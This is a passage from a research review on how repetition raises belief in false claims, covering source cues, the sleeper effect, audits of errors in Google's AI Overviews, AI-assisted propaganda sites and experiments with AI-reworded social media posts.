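In every comparison by Pennycook and colleagues, repetition had a smaller effect when stories were tagged as disputed. Their data therefore fit a small benefit from tags at least as well as none, although they concluded that tagging is not an effective solution. The tags did not backfire, which some researchers had feared because a correction repeats the false claim. Ye and colleagues also consider that fear less warranted than it once seemed.

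The word "disputed" may be part of the problem, because readers can take it to mean that people disagree about a story, which is true of many accurate stories. Ye and colleagues cite research in which tags like this had little impact but more explicit labels, such as "false", eliminated the effect of repetition. Their own average for labels seems to contradict this, but their example of a label is the "disputed" tag, so the five results may mix vague labels with plain ones. Plain "false" labels probably work better, but there is little evidence for them.

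### Forgetting who said it

An unreliable source is a less direct cue than a tag, because the reader has to connect the claim with its source and the source with its track record. Pennycook and colleagues describe how Begg, Anas and Farinacci tested this in 1992. Participants read statements attributed to people with male or female names, and learned that either all the men or all the women were lying. When they later judged old and new statements without names, they rated the liars' statements as truer than the new ones.

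*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1998 experiment by Law in which people read short marketing claims, such as how many transcontinental passengers British Airways had flown. Some claims supposedly came from a consumer report and others from a television commercial. Fifteen minutes later, people judged the claims without seeing their sources. They rated claims from the consumer report as truer than those from the commercial only when they remembered the source. When they had forgotten it, they rated claims from the commercial as truer than new claims. This fits the view of Begg, Anas and Farinacci that familiarity can outlast memory for the source.

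In five experiments reported in *Reading is believing* (Henkel and Mattson, 2011), students read statements from one reliable and one unreliable source. They rated statements as truer when they had read them several times, whichever source the statements came from. This happened after short and long delays, and whether the students learned about the unreliable source before or after reading. Repetition also improved their memory for where the statements came from, but evidently not enough to stop the rise in belief.

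These experiments seem to conflict with the pooled figure, in which people believed repeated claims from unreliable sources less than new ones. Law's result suggests that both could happen because participants believe repeated claims less than new ones, on average, when most of them remember the source, and more when most forget it. If so, a single average for source cues depends heavily on how memorable the researchers made the sources and how soon they ran the test.

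### The sleeper effect

If people forget the source faster than the message, a message from an untrustworthy source could become more persuasive with time, even without a second exposure. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Carl Hovland and colleagues noticed it among American soldiers during the Second World War, whose opinions had changed more nine weeks after watching an army propaganda film than five days after.

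Hovland first supposed that the soldiers had forgotten that the film was propaganda. But in later experiments, people could often still name the unreliable source when asked. He then proposed that the link between a message and its source weakens in memory, so that thinking of one no longer brings the other to mind. In 1988, after seventeen experiments, Pratkanis and colleagues argued instead that the message and the discrediting information have separate effects, which fade at different speeds.

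Invented numbers can illustrate their account. Suppose a message raises someone's opinion of a product by 2 points, and the news that its author is unreliable lowers it by 2, so the opinion doesn't change at first. Two weeks later, the message still raises the opinion by 1 point, but the news lowers it by only 0.4. The person's opinion is now 0.6 points higher than before they saw the message.

The sleeper effect has proved hard to reproduce. By 1974, so many attempts had failed that Gillig and Greenwald published a paper asking whether it was time to lay the idea to rest. Part of the disagreement arises because the name covers two different findings. In the stronger version, belief in a discredited message rises over time. In the weaker one, belief in a message from a trusted source falls over time, which narrows the gap between the two sources. Ordinary forgetting is enough to explain the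 weaker version, so it is not evidence that belief in discredited claims recovers.

Later work suggests that the stronger version of the sleeper effect occurs, but only under particular conditions. Pratkanis and colleagues found it mostly when people learned about the source after reading the message. A 2004 meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín agreed, and added that both the message and the discrediting information must have a strong initial effect. Delayed feedback also comes after people have read the claim, so the strong results for it in the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues may not last.

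In a 2021 experiment, Grady, Ditto and Loftus put warnings on fabricated news headlines and found that belief in those headlines had increased two weeks later. Placing the warning before the headline made the increase smaller but did not prevent it.

Forgetting a label matters less if the effect of repetition fades first. Henderson and colleagues found that the gain in belief from a single exposure to trivia shrank by about four-fifths within a month, so by the time someone has forgotten a label, there may be little gain left for it to suppress. The risk is greater if the person keeps seeing the claim without its label.

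### A source in plain view

Readers don't have to remember a source if they can see it while they judge the claim, as they usually can on social media. In the first of four experiments by Nadarevic and colleagues, 87 Norwegian students rated statements on social issues from 1 to 6. The average was 4.36 with an expert source such as a university, 4.06 with no source and 3.73 with a stranger in an unrelated job, such as a furniture restorer.

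The other three experiments added repetition, and the sources appeared only in the test phase. The last two used headlines in the style of Facebook posts, attributed to either real German news outlets or made-up ones.

| Participants | Type of source | Trusted source | No source | Doubtful source | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Expert or stranger | 4.55 | 4.17 | 3.88 | 4.11 | 4.28 |
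| 64 | Real or made-up outlet | 3.90 | 3.49 | 3.43 | 3.48 | 3.73 |
| 80 | Real or made-up outlet | 3.61 | – | 3.33 | 3.37 | 3.91 |

People believed statements less when they came from a doubtful source, but the researchers found no sign that the source changed the effect of repetition. Repetition raised belief by a similar amount whether the source was trusted or doubtful.

On average, the 80 participants rated headlines from a made-up outlet 0.14 points below the overall average and headlines from a real one 0.14 points above it. Adding these differences to the averages for repeated and new headlines gives about 3.77 for a repeated headline from a made-up outlet and 3.51 for a new headline from a real one. Participants believed the repeated headline from the made-up outlet more, and the difference was statistically significant.

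People also believed a trusted source less when it contradicted something they had read. Some participants first saw that Turkey produces 70% of the world's hazelnuts and later that Italy does, or the reverse. They gave these altered headlines an average rating of 3.14, compared with 3.37 for new headlines, and the drop was similar for real and made-up outlets. Participants did not know which version was true, so whichever came first had an advantage. A reliable outlet that publishes the correct figure a week after a false one has spread may therefore be at a disadvantage with readers who remember the false one.

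People also don't always believe a claim less when they distrust its source. The 64 participants rated the made-up outlets' trustworthiness at 3.5 out of 9, against 7.0 for the real outlets, yet they believed headlines from made-up outlets about as much as headlines with no source. In the other experiment, attributing information to strangers did lower belief. The two experiments differed in materials and country as well as in the type of source, so it is unclear why their results differed.

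### Liars and people indifferent to the truth

A source can be unreliable in more than one way. In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who know the truth and try to mislead, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. He argued that bullshitting does more damage in the long run because people tolerate it more readily.

Petrocelli, Rice and Curran tested a version of this question with repeated statements in *When fools have greater influence than liars* (2026). Dolan's *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (2026) reports that in the first of three experiments, 204 students rated 42 statements, half of them true, that supposedly came from an average person, a known liar or a known bullshitter. They believed the average person most and the liar least.

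In the second experiment, 293 students rated how interesting 66 statements were, seeing some once and others twice. They later rated the truth of 88 statements, old and new. Some students learned that the author had instructions to include lies, and others that the author had instructions to write without regard for the truth. A control group learned only that some statements were false. Half the students learned this before reading anything, and half just before the truth ratings.

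When information about the source came first, it reduced the effect of repetition in all the groups. When it came afterwards, students in the liar and control groups corrected their judgments, but those in the bullshitter group still rated repeated false statements as highly truthful. The effect of repetition was larger in that condition than in any other.

The same pattern appeared in the third experiment, where the researchers told all 318 students that exactly half of the statements were false. A statement from the bullshitter was then as likely to be false as one from the liar, so an expectation that the liar would say more false things can't explain the pattern. Students may find it easier to reject a claim when they imagine somebody intending to deceive them.

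The result for late warnings is surprising because it conflicts with the experiments by Jalbert and colleagues. The information Petrocelli, Rice and Curran gave may have been more vivid because it described a particular author's instructions, but that would not explain why the control group also corrected its judgments. Until other teams repeat the experiments, the difference between liars and bullshitters is more believable than the finding that late warnings work. Petrocelli also points out that students only read a description of the author and never watched someone disregard the truth. The statements were also neutral trivia.

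Earlier work on attitudes had similar results. In a test of the sleeper effect, *Bullshit Can be More Persuasive Than Lies* (Petrocelli, Seta and Seta, 2022) found that people who learned that a message was bullshit held attitudes closer to it than people who learned that it was dishonest, both immediately and after a delay. Dolan describes a similar study from 2023 that used an advertisement for an invented gluten-free pizza. Two weeks later, people warned about a bullshitter liked the pizza more than people warned about a liar. The immediate difference in the 2022 study suggests that calling a message bullshit discredits it less from the start, so a gap after two weeks need not mean that belief grew in the meantime.

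### Repetition can improve a source's reputation

So far this section has assumed that people already know how far to trust a source and judge its claims accordingly. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports four preregistered experiments in which repeating statements also made their source seem more credible.

Repeated exposure could weaken source cues in everyday use. A person who keeps seeing an unfamiliar outlet's claims may come to believe both the claims and the outlet, and then be more inclined to believe its next claim. Nadarevic and colleagues found that a credible source and repetition each add to belief, so the two effects would accumulate, though this sequence is inferred from separate experiments.

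The gain in credibility probably has limits, because repeating a claim within a single text can reduce trust in the speaker, as it did in Koch and Zerback's experiment. Readers have less reason to be suspicious when the repetition is spread over days or across different posts.

### What a source cue needs in order to work

A source cue offsets repetition if it lowers belief by more than repetition raises it. Because people don't always have the source in mind, the share of claims for which they do must be greater than

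gain from repetition / drop in belief when the source is in mind.

In Nadarevic and colleagues' data, naming a stranger as the source lowered ratings by 0.29 points compared with no source, and repetition raised them by 0.17. Readers would therefore need to remember the source of about 59% of the claims to offset the effect of repetition. Naming a made-up outlet lowered ratings by only 0.06 points, while repetition raised them by 0.25, so readers could remember every source and still end up believing repeated claims more. These calculations assume that a remembered source works as well as a visible one, which probably overstates the effect of remembering.

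The cue therefore has to make people doubt the claim itself. Participants knew that the made-up outlets were untrustworthy, and students knew that the bullshitter ignored the truth, but neither group reliably rated the claims lower. Labeling a claim false leaves less to interpretation than labeling it disputed or describing its author's habits.

As with general warnings, people should see the cue by the time they first read the claim, and again whenever they have to judge it. Nadarevic and colleagues suggest that platforms give outlets badges marking them as trusted or dubious, with politically independent institutions deciding who gets them. Readers would see the badge on each of the outlet's posts, so they would not have to remember its record, but they would not see it when someone else repeated the claim in their own words.

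## How often do people meet the same AI-made falsehood?

Repetition can raise belief in an AI-made falsehood only if the same person meets it at least twice. Because most of the gain from a single exposure fades within a month, the most useful figure would be the chance that someone who has read a false claim meets it again within a few weeks. Auditors have measured how often AI search answers contain errors, and researchers have measured how much AI helps propagandists publish. Unlike most of the evidence on belief, these figures describe real AI-made content, but they don't include the chance that a reader meets the same claim again.

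### Errors in Google's AI Overviews

Many people encounter AI-written text in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) cite Google's figure of more than two billion users and note that many of them may not realise a machine wrote the answer.

The best-known accuracy figures for Google's AI overviews come from Oumi, an AI startup that tested them at the request of the New York Times. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions with known answers. An AI model compared each overview with the known answer. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google upgraded the model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, according to Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the New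 York Times article. One overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. This largely answers the first objection but not the second. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that SimpleQA keeps only questions that at least one AI model got wrong in a preliminary test, so Overviews probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary searches.

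The New York Times reporters raised a different problem, that an AI grader can also make mistakes. Oumi checked its graders by hand, but only on a small sample. It also did not test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results.

The article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is too high because it assumes that every Google search produces an overview. Google handles about five trillion searches a year, or 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make 51 million of those answers wrong. Xu and colleagues found an overview on 13.7% of the 55,393 trending searches they ran in March and April 2026, which would lower the estimate to about seven million an hour. Even this lower figure applies an error rate from hard questions to every kind of search.

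### Claims that the reader wasn't looking for

Oumi's accuracy figure covers only the answer to the question. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the average overview contained about 13 separate claims, so a reader looking for one fact may also see a dozen others. These incidental exposures matter most for repetition, but auditors have mainly checked whether the cited pages support the claims, not whether the claims are true.

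Xu and colleagues used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other on 1.4%. During the Artemis II launch, for example, an overview described the mission as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it.

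The true share of unsupported claims is probably below 11.0%. Xu and colleagues did not collect text from social media and video sites, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather claims also failed the check because the cited page had changed by the time the researchers saved it.

The results for health questions are more worrying. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and used an AI model to grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Of the 2,065 overviews for which the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% made such a claim.

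Of 861 overviews, 93.4% passed a general check for factual errors, but 28% of those that passed still made an error the physicians had named. Checking against a specific list catches mistakes that a general impression misses. The 22.2% covers only questions where physicians expected a particular mistake, and those questions were much longer than typical searches, so it is not an error rate for health searches. Most of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for missing information, which can harm a patient but leaves no false claim to repeat.

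| Audit | Searches | Wrong or harmful content | Claims that cited pages did not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, February 2026 | Hard factual questions | 9% of answers | 33% |
| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | Trending searches | Not tested | 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Health questions | 22% where physicians had named an error | 43% of claims with a citation |

The last column varies partly because the auditors used different methods. Oumi checked claims against the passages Google linked, while Xu and colleagues used whole pages. The column is also a poor guide to accuracy, since Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how accurate it was. A claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it, and a page that fully supports a claim can itself be false.

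### A rough count per person

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors Google shows one person. Five trillion searches a year by 2.5 billion users is an average of 2,000 each. If 13.7% of those searches show an overview with 13 claims, the person sees about 3,600 claims a year. If a cited page contradicts 2.7% of those claims, the person sees about 95 contradicted claims a year, or nearly two a week.

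The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. People don't read every line, and half of the trending searches were about sport. The count also leaves out chatbots, social media, and false claims that the cited pages support.

Even if the estimate were exact, it would count errors, not repetitions. If the person meets 1% of those 95 claims again within a month, repetition affects about one belief a year, compared with up to 28 if they meet 30% again. The audits don't show which figure is closer to the truth, because the auditors did not follow individual users.

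### How much more can propagandists publish?

Propagandists spread falsehoods on purpose and want people to see them repeatedly. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from other sites word for word. They then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a particular slant and to rate which ones were worth using. The researchers could date the change because the site accidentally published parts of the model's instructions.

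After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI, and it covered a wider range of topics. Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes at the same time, such as more staff.

To test whether quality suffered, they showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the change. Both sets made readers agree more with the article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible with either set. The experiment measured the effect of reading an article, not of seeing a claim again.

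DC Weekly published 22,889 articles between April and November 2023, or about 660 a week. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency needed 400 people to publish almost 1,000 pieces a week at the height of its 2016 campaign. The comparison is loose because the agency's staff wrote posts and ran fake personas, while the site mostly copied or rewrote news.

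The number of falsehoods did not rise as much as the number of articles. Wack and colleagues think most of the articles were there to make the site look like a real newspaper. Among them, the operators placed more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media posts repeated one story, which claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. How often a reader on social media saw that claim depended more on those posts than on the number of articles on the site.

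### Counting AI-written news sites

NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, announced in March that it had identified more than 3,000 "AI content farms", its term for sites that publish large amounts of AI-generated and often inaccurate news. Software flags sites with a lot of AI-written text, and human analysts then remove false positives. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* reports 3,006 sites, more than double the number a year earlier, with another 300 to 500 appearing each month. NewsGuard found them in 16 languages.

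*He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports a far higher count of more than 15,000 sites in French alone. The two counts must be based on different definitions or search methods, so neither is a reliable estimate of how many such sites exist.

Site counts are also weak evidence of how often readers see the same falsehood. Thousands of sites with few visitors might produce fewer repeat exposures than one popular account. Not everything on these sites is false, and ten sites could publish ten different errors or the same one.

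### Many different errors or one repeated error

An error rate does not distinguish between a person who reads fifty different false claims once each and a person who reads one false claim fifty times. The first may be misinformed about fifty subjects without any effect from repetition, while the second has read the same claim often enough for repetition to have most of its effect.

Whether errors recur depends on where they come from. Suppose that an AI search tool answers a question wrongly 9% of the time, and that a person asks it twice. If each mistake is a fresh slip, spread evenly over ten possible wrong answers, the chance of getting the same wrong answer both times is

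0.09 × 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.08%.

If the mistakes come instead from a faulty page that the tool uses every time, the tool gives the same wrong answer both times for 9% of questions. That is more than a hundred times as often as in the first case, even though the error rate is the same.

Real overviews fall between these extremes. Google may generate a new answer for every search, so two identical searches seconds apart can produce a right answer and a wrong one. Auditors could estimate what share of falsehoods recur by asking each question many times and comparing the wrong answers.

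### Why the same error comes back

The most visible cause is a single bad web page. The Miami Herald reports that Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post claiming he had won a made-up hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google's AI overview named him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating. Google said most such cases come from unrealistic searches, and few people would search for this one. But an invented page about a new product or an obscure medicine could be the only one on its subject, and then every AI tool that searches the web may find it.

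A network of websites can also supply a message to many chatbot answers at once. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR in October that ChatGPT was picking up material from such sites before the midterm elections, while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races, and about half of the responses tested (19) cited at least one article from the network. One of the sites had published sixteen stories, all about the same candidate. NPR's findings concern false identity more than false claims, but they show how a voter who asks several questions could keep meeting one campaign's material.

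Shared training data is another possible cause, because companies train models on much of the same public text and several models could learn the same mistake. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, also describes a feedback loop in which AI-written errors end up on the web and then in the training data of later models. This worry is reasonable, but the essay is conceptual and does not measure how often models share an error.

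A user's question can also lead different AI tools to repeat the same falsehood. According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), Perplexity and the Arc search engine both described "Jevin's theory of social echoes" as real, although someone had made it up for the test. A user who tried both would have been told twice that the theory exists, even if the tools invented different details.

Coordinated posting is the most direct cause of repeated exposure, because the operators choose which claim to repeat and where. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency spread its material across 470 pages, accounts and groups. After investigators exposed DC Weekly, its operators quickly set up several similar sites to keep spreading false stories. With AI, each account can word the claim differently, which makes the repetition harder to count.

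### Repeats per person

Even good data on views do not show how often each person saw a claim. O'Leary (2026) reports in *What's the harm?* that the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact and the University of Westminster analysed 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation, which had received tens of millions of views. If the total were 20 million, it could mean that 20 million people each saw one piece once, without any repetition, or that a million people each saw the same piece twenty times.

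The audits, site counts and view totals therefore don't measure how many times each person saw the same false claim. To measure that, researchers would have to record what the same people read over several weeks and match claims by meaning, since AI tools often reword them.

The average number of repeats would not show how often most people meet the same falsehood, because exposure to false content can be extremely uneven. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, found that 1% of the registered voters they studied accounted for 80% of exposures to fake-news sources. If 10,000 people had 10,000 exposures divided that way, 100 of them would have 80 each, while the other 9,900 would average about one for every five people, so most would rarely see any falsehood twice. But the researchers counted exposures to sources, not claims,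 so 80 exposures could still be to 80 different stories.

Those results predate generative AI, and exposure to errors in AI answers may be less concentrated. People have to follow certain accounts or visit certain sites to see much fake news, whereas an ordinary search can produce an AI Overview. Exposure still depends on how people search. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and only 9.5% of others, and they suspect that people who search this way tend to know less about the subject. If so, the people who see the most overviews are also the least able to recognise a false claim when they see it again.

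## What changes when AI makes the repeated claims?

Counting how often people meet AI-made falsehoods would not show whether those repetitions change belief as repeated trivia does, and only a few researchers have tested this directly. One team compared identical social media posts with AI-reworded versions and found that the reworded posts raised belief too little to be sure of any effect. Another repeated AI-generated images and found that they seemed more genuine than new ones. Together with experiments on wording, sources and AI-written news, these results suggest that AI mainly changes how many versions and apparent sources a claim can have. There is little sign that it makes each repetition more powerful.

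### Identical posts and AI-reworded posts

Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, used messages from two real Twitter campaigns. #StopTheSteal falsely claimed that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen, and #Plandemic falsely claimed that a group of elites was using COVID-19 and a vaccine to gain money and power. Accounts in both campaigns had posted the same text many times. The researchers used an OpenAI model to reword these messages, which made the vocabulary about 44% more varied but kept most of the meaning. Because people invented the claims, the experiment tests only the effect of AI rewording.

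In 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to three groups and showed them a page of ten posts for each campaign. For one group, seven of the ten posts were worded identically. For the second, the seven posts were reworded versions of one message. The control group saw no repeated message. Right after each page, participants rated how true they found one exact post, a related claim and the campaign's broader narrative, each on a six-point scale. They also estimated how widely other people accepted the narrative and said how likely they were to share a post.

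The table shows how far each group differed from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Identical posts | Reworded posts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact post | 0.006 (−0.152 to 0.164) | 0.133 (−0.021 to 0.287) |
| Belief in a related claim | 0.129 (0.000 to 0.259) | 0.049 (−0.081 to 0.179) |
| Belief in the broader narrative | 0.079 (−0.052 to 0.211) | 0.020 (−0.112 to 0.151) |
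| Perceived consensus | 1.200 (−0.281 to 2.680) | 1.727 (0.246 to 3.208) |
| Willingness to share | −0.187 (−0.299 to −0.075) | −0.055 (−0.168 to 0.058) |

Neither kind of repetition raised belief significantly, although all six estimates are above zero. Reworded posts did raise perceived consensus, a person's estimate of how many others accept a claim. The increase was less than two points if participants gave their estimates on a scale from 0 to 100. They probably did, because the interval for consensus is about eleven times as wide as the one for belief in the same narrative.

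Dash and colleagues found no significant difference between reworded and identical posts in their effect on perceived consensus (0.527, with an interval from −0.960 to 2.015) or willingness to share (0.083, from −0.008 to 0.175). The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI rewording works better than copying and pasting, although the researchers emphasise that only the reworded posts raised perceived consensus and only the identical ones made people less willing to share. Rewording did make the repetition less conspicuous. When the researchers asked people to recall the posts, some in the identical group answered that the messages had been copied and pasted.

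### Was starting belief too low?

Dash and colleagues suggest that participants' existing doubts about the claims kept belief from rising. Repetition has its largest effect on claims people are unsure about. Average ratings were 2.48 for the exact posts, 2.86 for the related claims and 2.66 for the broader narratives.

An exploratory analysis by political party gives this explanation some support. In the control group, Republicans rated the exact posts 3.93 on average, near the middle of the scale, and Democrats rated them 2.01. Reworded posts raised belief by 0.304 points more among Republicans than among Democrats (interval 0.005 to 0.603), as expected if doubt limits the effect. But the interval almost reaches zero, and the researchers had not planned this comparison. Republicans may also have been more receptive because the claims suited their politics.

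If Fazio and colleagues are right about implausible statements, low starting belief should shrink the effect without removing it. Bowes and Fazio's claims are a useful comparison because they started from similar ratings. One repetition raised ratings by 0.08 points for their conspiracy theories and 0.15 for the matched trivia. The gain of 0.133 for reworded posts falls between those figures, so it may well be a real effect of ordinary size for claims that most people doubt.

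Bowes and Fazio could detect such small gains partly because they compared each person's ratings of repeated and new claims. Dash and colleagues compared different groups of people, whose opinions of these campaigns varied widely. Their published margins of error imply that individual ratings had a spread of roughly 1.2 to 1.8 points. The top of the interval for reworded posts, 0.287 points, then corresponds to an effect size of about 0.16 to 0.23. The data are evidence against an effect as large as 0.37, the average across all studies, but are compatible with 0.17, the average for headlines.

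The design may also have weakened the effect. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that each group judged a campaign's claims without the usual mix of repeated and new ones, so the repeated claims could not feel easier to process by comparison. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, the average effect was 0.17 when one group judged repeated claims and another judged new ones, and 0.38 when the same people judged both. But only five results used separate groups, and their interval runs from −0.28 to 0.61.

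The control group also had some prior exposure to the claims. Everyone began the survey by answering questions about how familiar they were with the campaigns' narratives, and many must have heard these claims during 2020. Since the first exposure to a claim raises belief the most, seven more posts may have added little. Participants also strongly suspected that the posts were meant to persuade them, rating that intent above 5 out of 6 on average with either kind of repetition, and such suspicion can lower belief.

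Dash and colleagues regard their results as a likely lower bound, because a real campaign would reach people over weeks. More exposures, spaced further apart, may produce a larger effect. But participants rated the claims within minutes, when the effect of repetition is usually strongest, so a test a month later could have found a smaller one. A better test would repeat unfamiliar, moderately plausible AI-written claims and mix them with new ones.

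### Does varied wording matter?

A language model can easily produce hundreds of versions of one claim, so it matters whether repetition still increases belief when the wording changes. The meta-analysis showed no sign that rewording weakens the effect, but few of its results involved reworded claims.

Pillai and Fazio (2024), in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, tested reworded and identical claims on the same people. They collected true but little-known news stories, each with headlines from four outlets. One story had the headlines "In Florida City, a Hacker Tried to Poison the Drinking Water" and "Feds tracking down hacker who tried to poison Florida town's water supply". In the first experiment, participants rated how interesting the headlines were. They saw the same headline three times for some stories, while for others they saw three different headlines and then judged a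 fourth they had not seen.

The researchers also varied who shared the headlines. In the second experiment, the same headline appeared three times, either with the same person's photograph or with a different person's each time. In the third, either one person shared the same headline three times or three people each shared a different version. The table gives average truth ratings on a six-point scale.

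| What varied | Participants | New | Same wording, one source | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 262 | 3.64 | 3.84 (no source shown) | 3.81 |
| Number of people sharing | 229 | 3.66 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| Both | 227 | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.82 |

Repetition raised ratings by 0.13 to 0.20 points in every case, and varying the wording made no detectable difference. In the first experiment, the ratings were about eight times as likely if wording made no difference as if it did. Because the look of the sentence changed each time, these results fit the view that people respond to how easily they understand its meaning.

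Rewording a false claim helps people spread it because the repetition still works but is harder to spot. It doesn't seem to make each repetition more convincing. Social media platforms have looked for identical posts to limit copied campaigns, and reworded posts can escape such filters. Dash and colleagues tried five AI-text detectors on their #StopTheSteal posts. The detectors averaged between 51% and 64% in telling the reworded posts from the originals, where guessing would give 50%.

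Varied wording may also make a falsehood harder to correct. Dash and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Gratton and colleagues found that false information was harder to correct after people had read it in different words than after they had read it in the same words. AI rewording could therefore do more harm than exact repetition, even if both increased belief equally at first.

### Many voices and one source

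Someone may believe a claim because it is easy to understand. If the claim seems to come from many people, perceived consensus can also persuade them, because they may infer that so many people would not all be wrong. That inference is often sensible, provided the people reached their views separately.

An invented example shows how much that condition matters. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 70% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false, and that the claim is as likely to be true as not. One endorsement raises the chance that it is true to 70%. Three independent endorsements raise it to

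0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 93%.

Three posts quoting the same expert leave the chance that the claim is true at 70%. If the posts quote three different experts but one operator invented them all, the posts are no evidence, and the chance stays at 50%.

People don't reliably make these distinctions. In six experiments, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) found that people took a familiar opinion to be a common one, even when they knew they had heard it repeatedly from a single group member. Repetition can therefore raise perceived consensus directly, so perceived consensus is not a separate defence against it.

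The number of apparent sources may matter more as posts accumulate. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025), participants saw mock social media posts about whether genetically modified crops are a good idea. They first saw one post on each side, then three sets of three posts that all took the same side. For some participants, every post cited a different expert. For others, the posts kept citing one expert, although each post came from a different news outlet and the wording varied.

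After the first set of three, confidence had risen by similar amounts in both groups. It then kept rising among people who saw new experts but levelled off among those who saw the same one. A second experiment, in which the experts opposed the crops, produced the same pattern. The two experiments included 278 people after exclusions.

People in this study were probably better than average at noticing a repeated source. The researchers excluded participants in the one-expert group who later picked out more than two expert names, which removed some of those who had lost track. Participants also read the posts back to back. Pillai and Fazio mixed their headlines in with others, and their participants hardly kept track of how many people had shared them. On average, those participants guessed 1.92 people when one person had shared the headlines and 2.11 when three had.

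The two sets of results are compatible. A reader who sees a claim three times in a busy feed probably judges it mostly by familiarity, while one who reads ten posts on the same question in a row may start to ask whether they come from different sources. AI could mislead even this more careful reader, because a campaign can give each post its own author, expert and phrasing. Checking for repeated names would then not reveal that the posts share a source.

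Malkoç (2026), in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, calls this the "synthetic chorus effect". The essay describes cloned websites, invented patient testimonials and artificial profiles that together support one false health claim within hours. Malkoç presents this as a hypothesis to test, and the experiments give it mixed support. Separate experts added confidence over ten posts, but separate sharers added nothing over three headlines, and reworded campaign posts raised perceived consensus only slightly.

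Perceived consensus could still affect people when familiarity does not. A reader may reject a rumour about a vaccine but come to think that most of their neighbours believe it, and that may affect what the reader says or does. Truth ratings would not measure this effect, so testing for it would require a study of behaviour.

### Do people believe AI-written news less?

Repeating AI-written claims might shift belief less if readers found those claims less believable from the start. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, tested first impressions among 27,227 people in 27 European countries. In May and June 2025, each participant read four real and four fake short news items about the war in Ukraine and rated from 1 to 4 how real each one seemed. People had written two of the real items and two of the fake ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o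 had written the other four, which came with AI-generated pictures. Participants did not know which were which.

Fake items received an average rating of 2.15 and real ones 2.60, so people could tell them apart to some extent. Whether AI or a human wrote the item mattered far less, with averages of 2.40 for AI and 2.34 for human writing. Among fake items, the averages were about 2.18 for AI and 2.12 for human writing. People were also about as willing to share AI-written items (1.86 out of 4) as human-written ones (1.84). The pattern was much the same in all 27 countries, and the gap between ratings of AI and human items was just as small among people with more education or higher scores on a test of reflection.

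The comparison is limited because all the items concerned one war, and because GPT-4o expanded the headlines of existing stories, so the AI items began with claims that people had already chosen. Other researchers have found larger differences in both directions. Stefkovics and Gere cite Spitale and colleagues, whose participants judged false posts by the older model GPT-3 more accurate than human-written ones, and Bashardoust and colleagues, whose American participants judged AI-written fake news about COVID-19 less accurate than human-written fake news.

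The European participants' answers make it more reasonable to apply the older experiments to AI text. They aren't direct evidence about repetition, because participants saw each item only once. But if readers neither recognise AI writing nor believe it less, a repeated AI-written claim should feel as familiar as a repeated human-written one. Knowing that AI wrote something could change this, so labels on AI content need separate tests.

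### Repeated images

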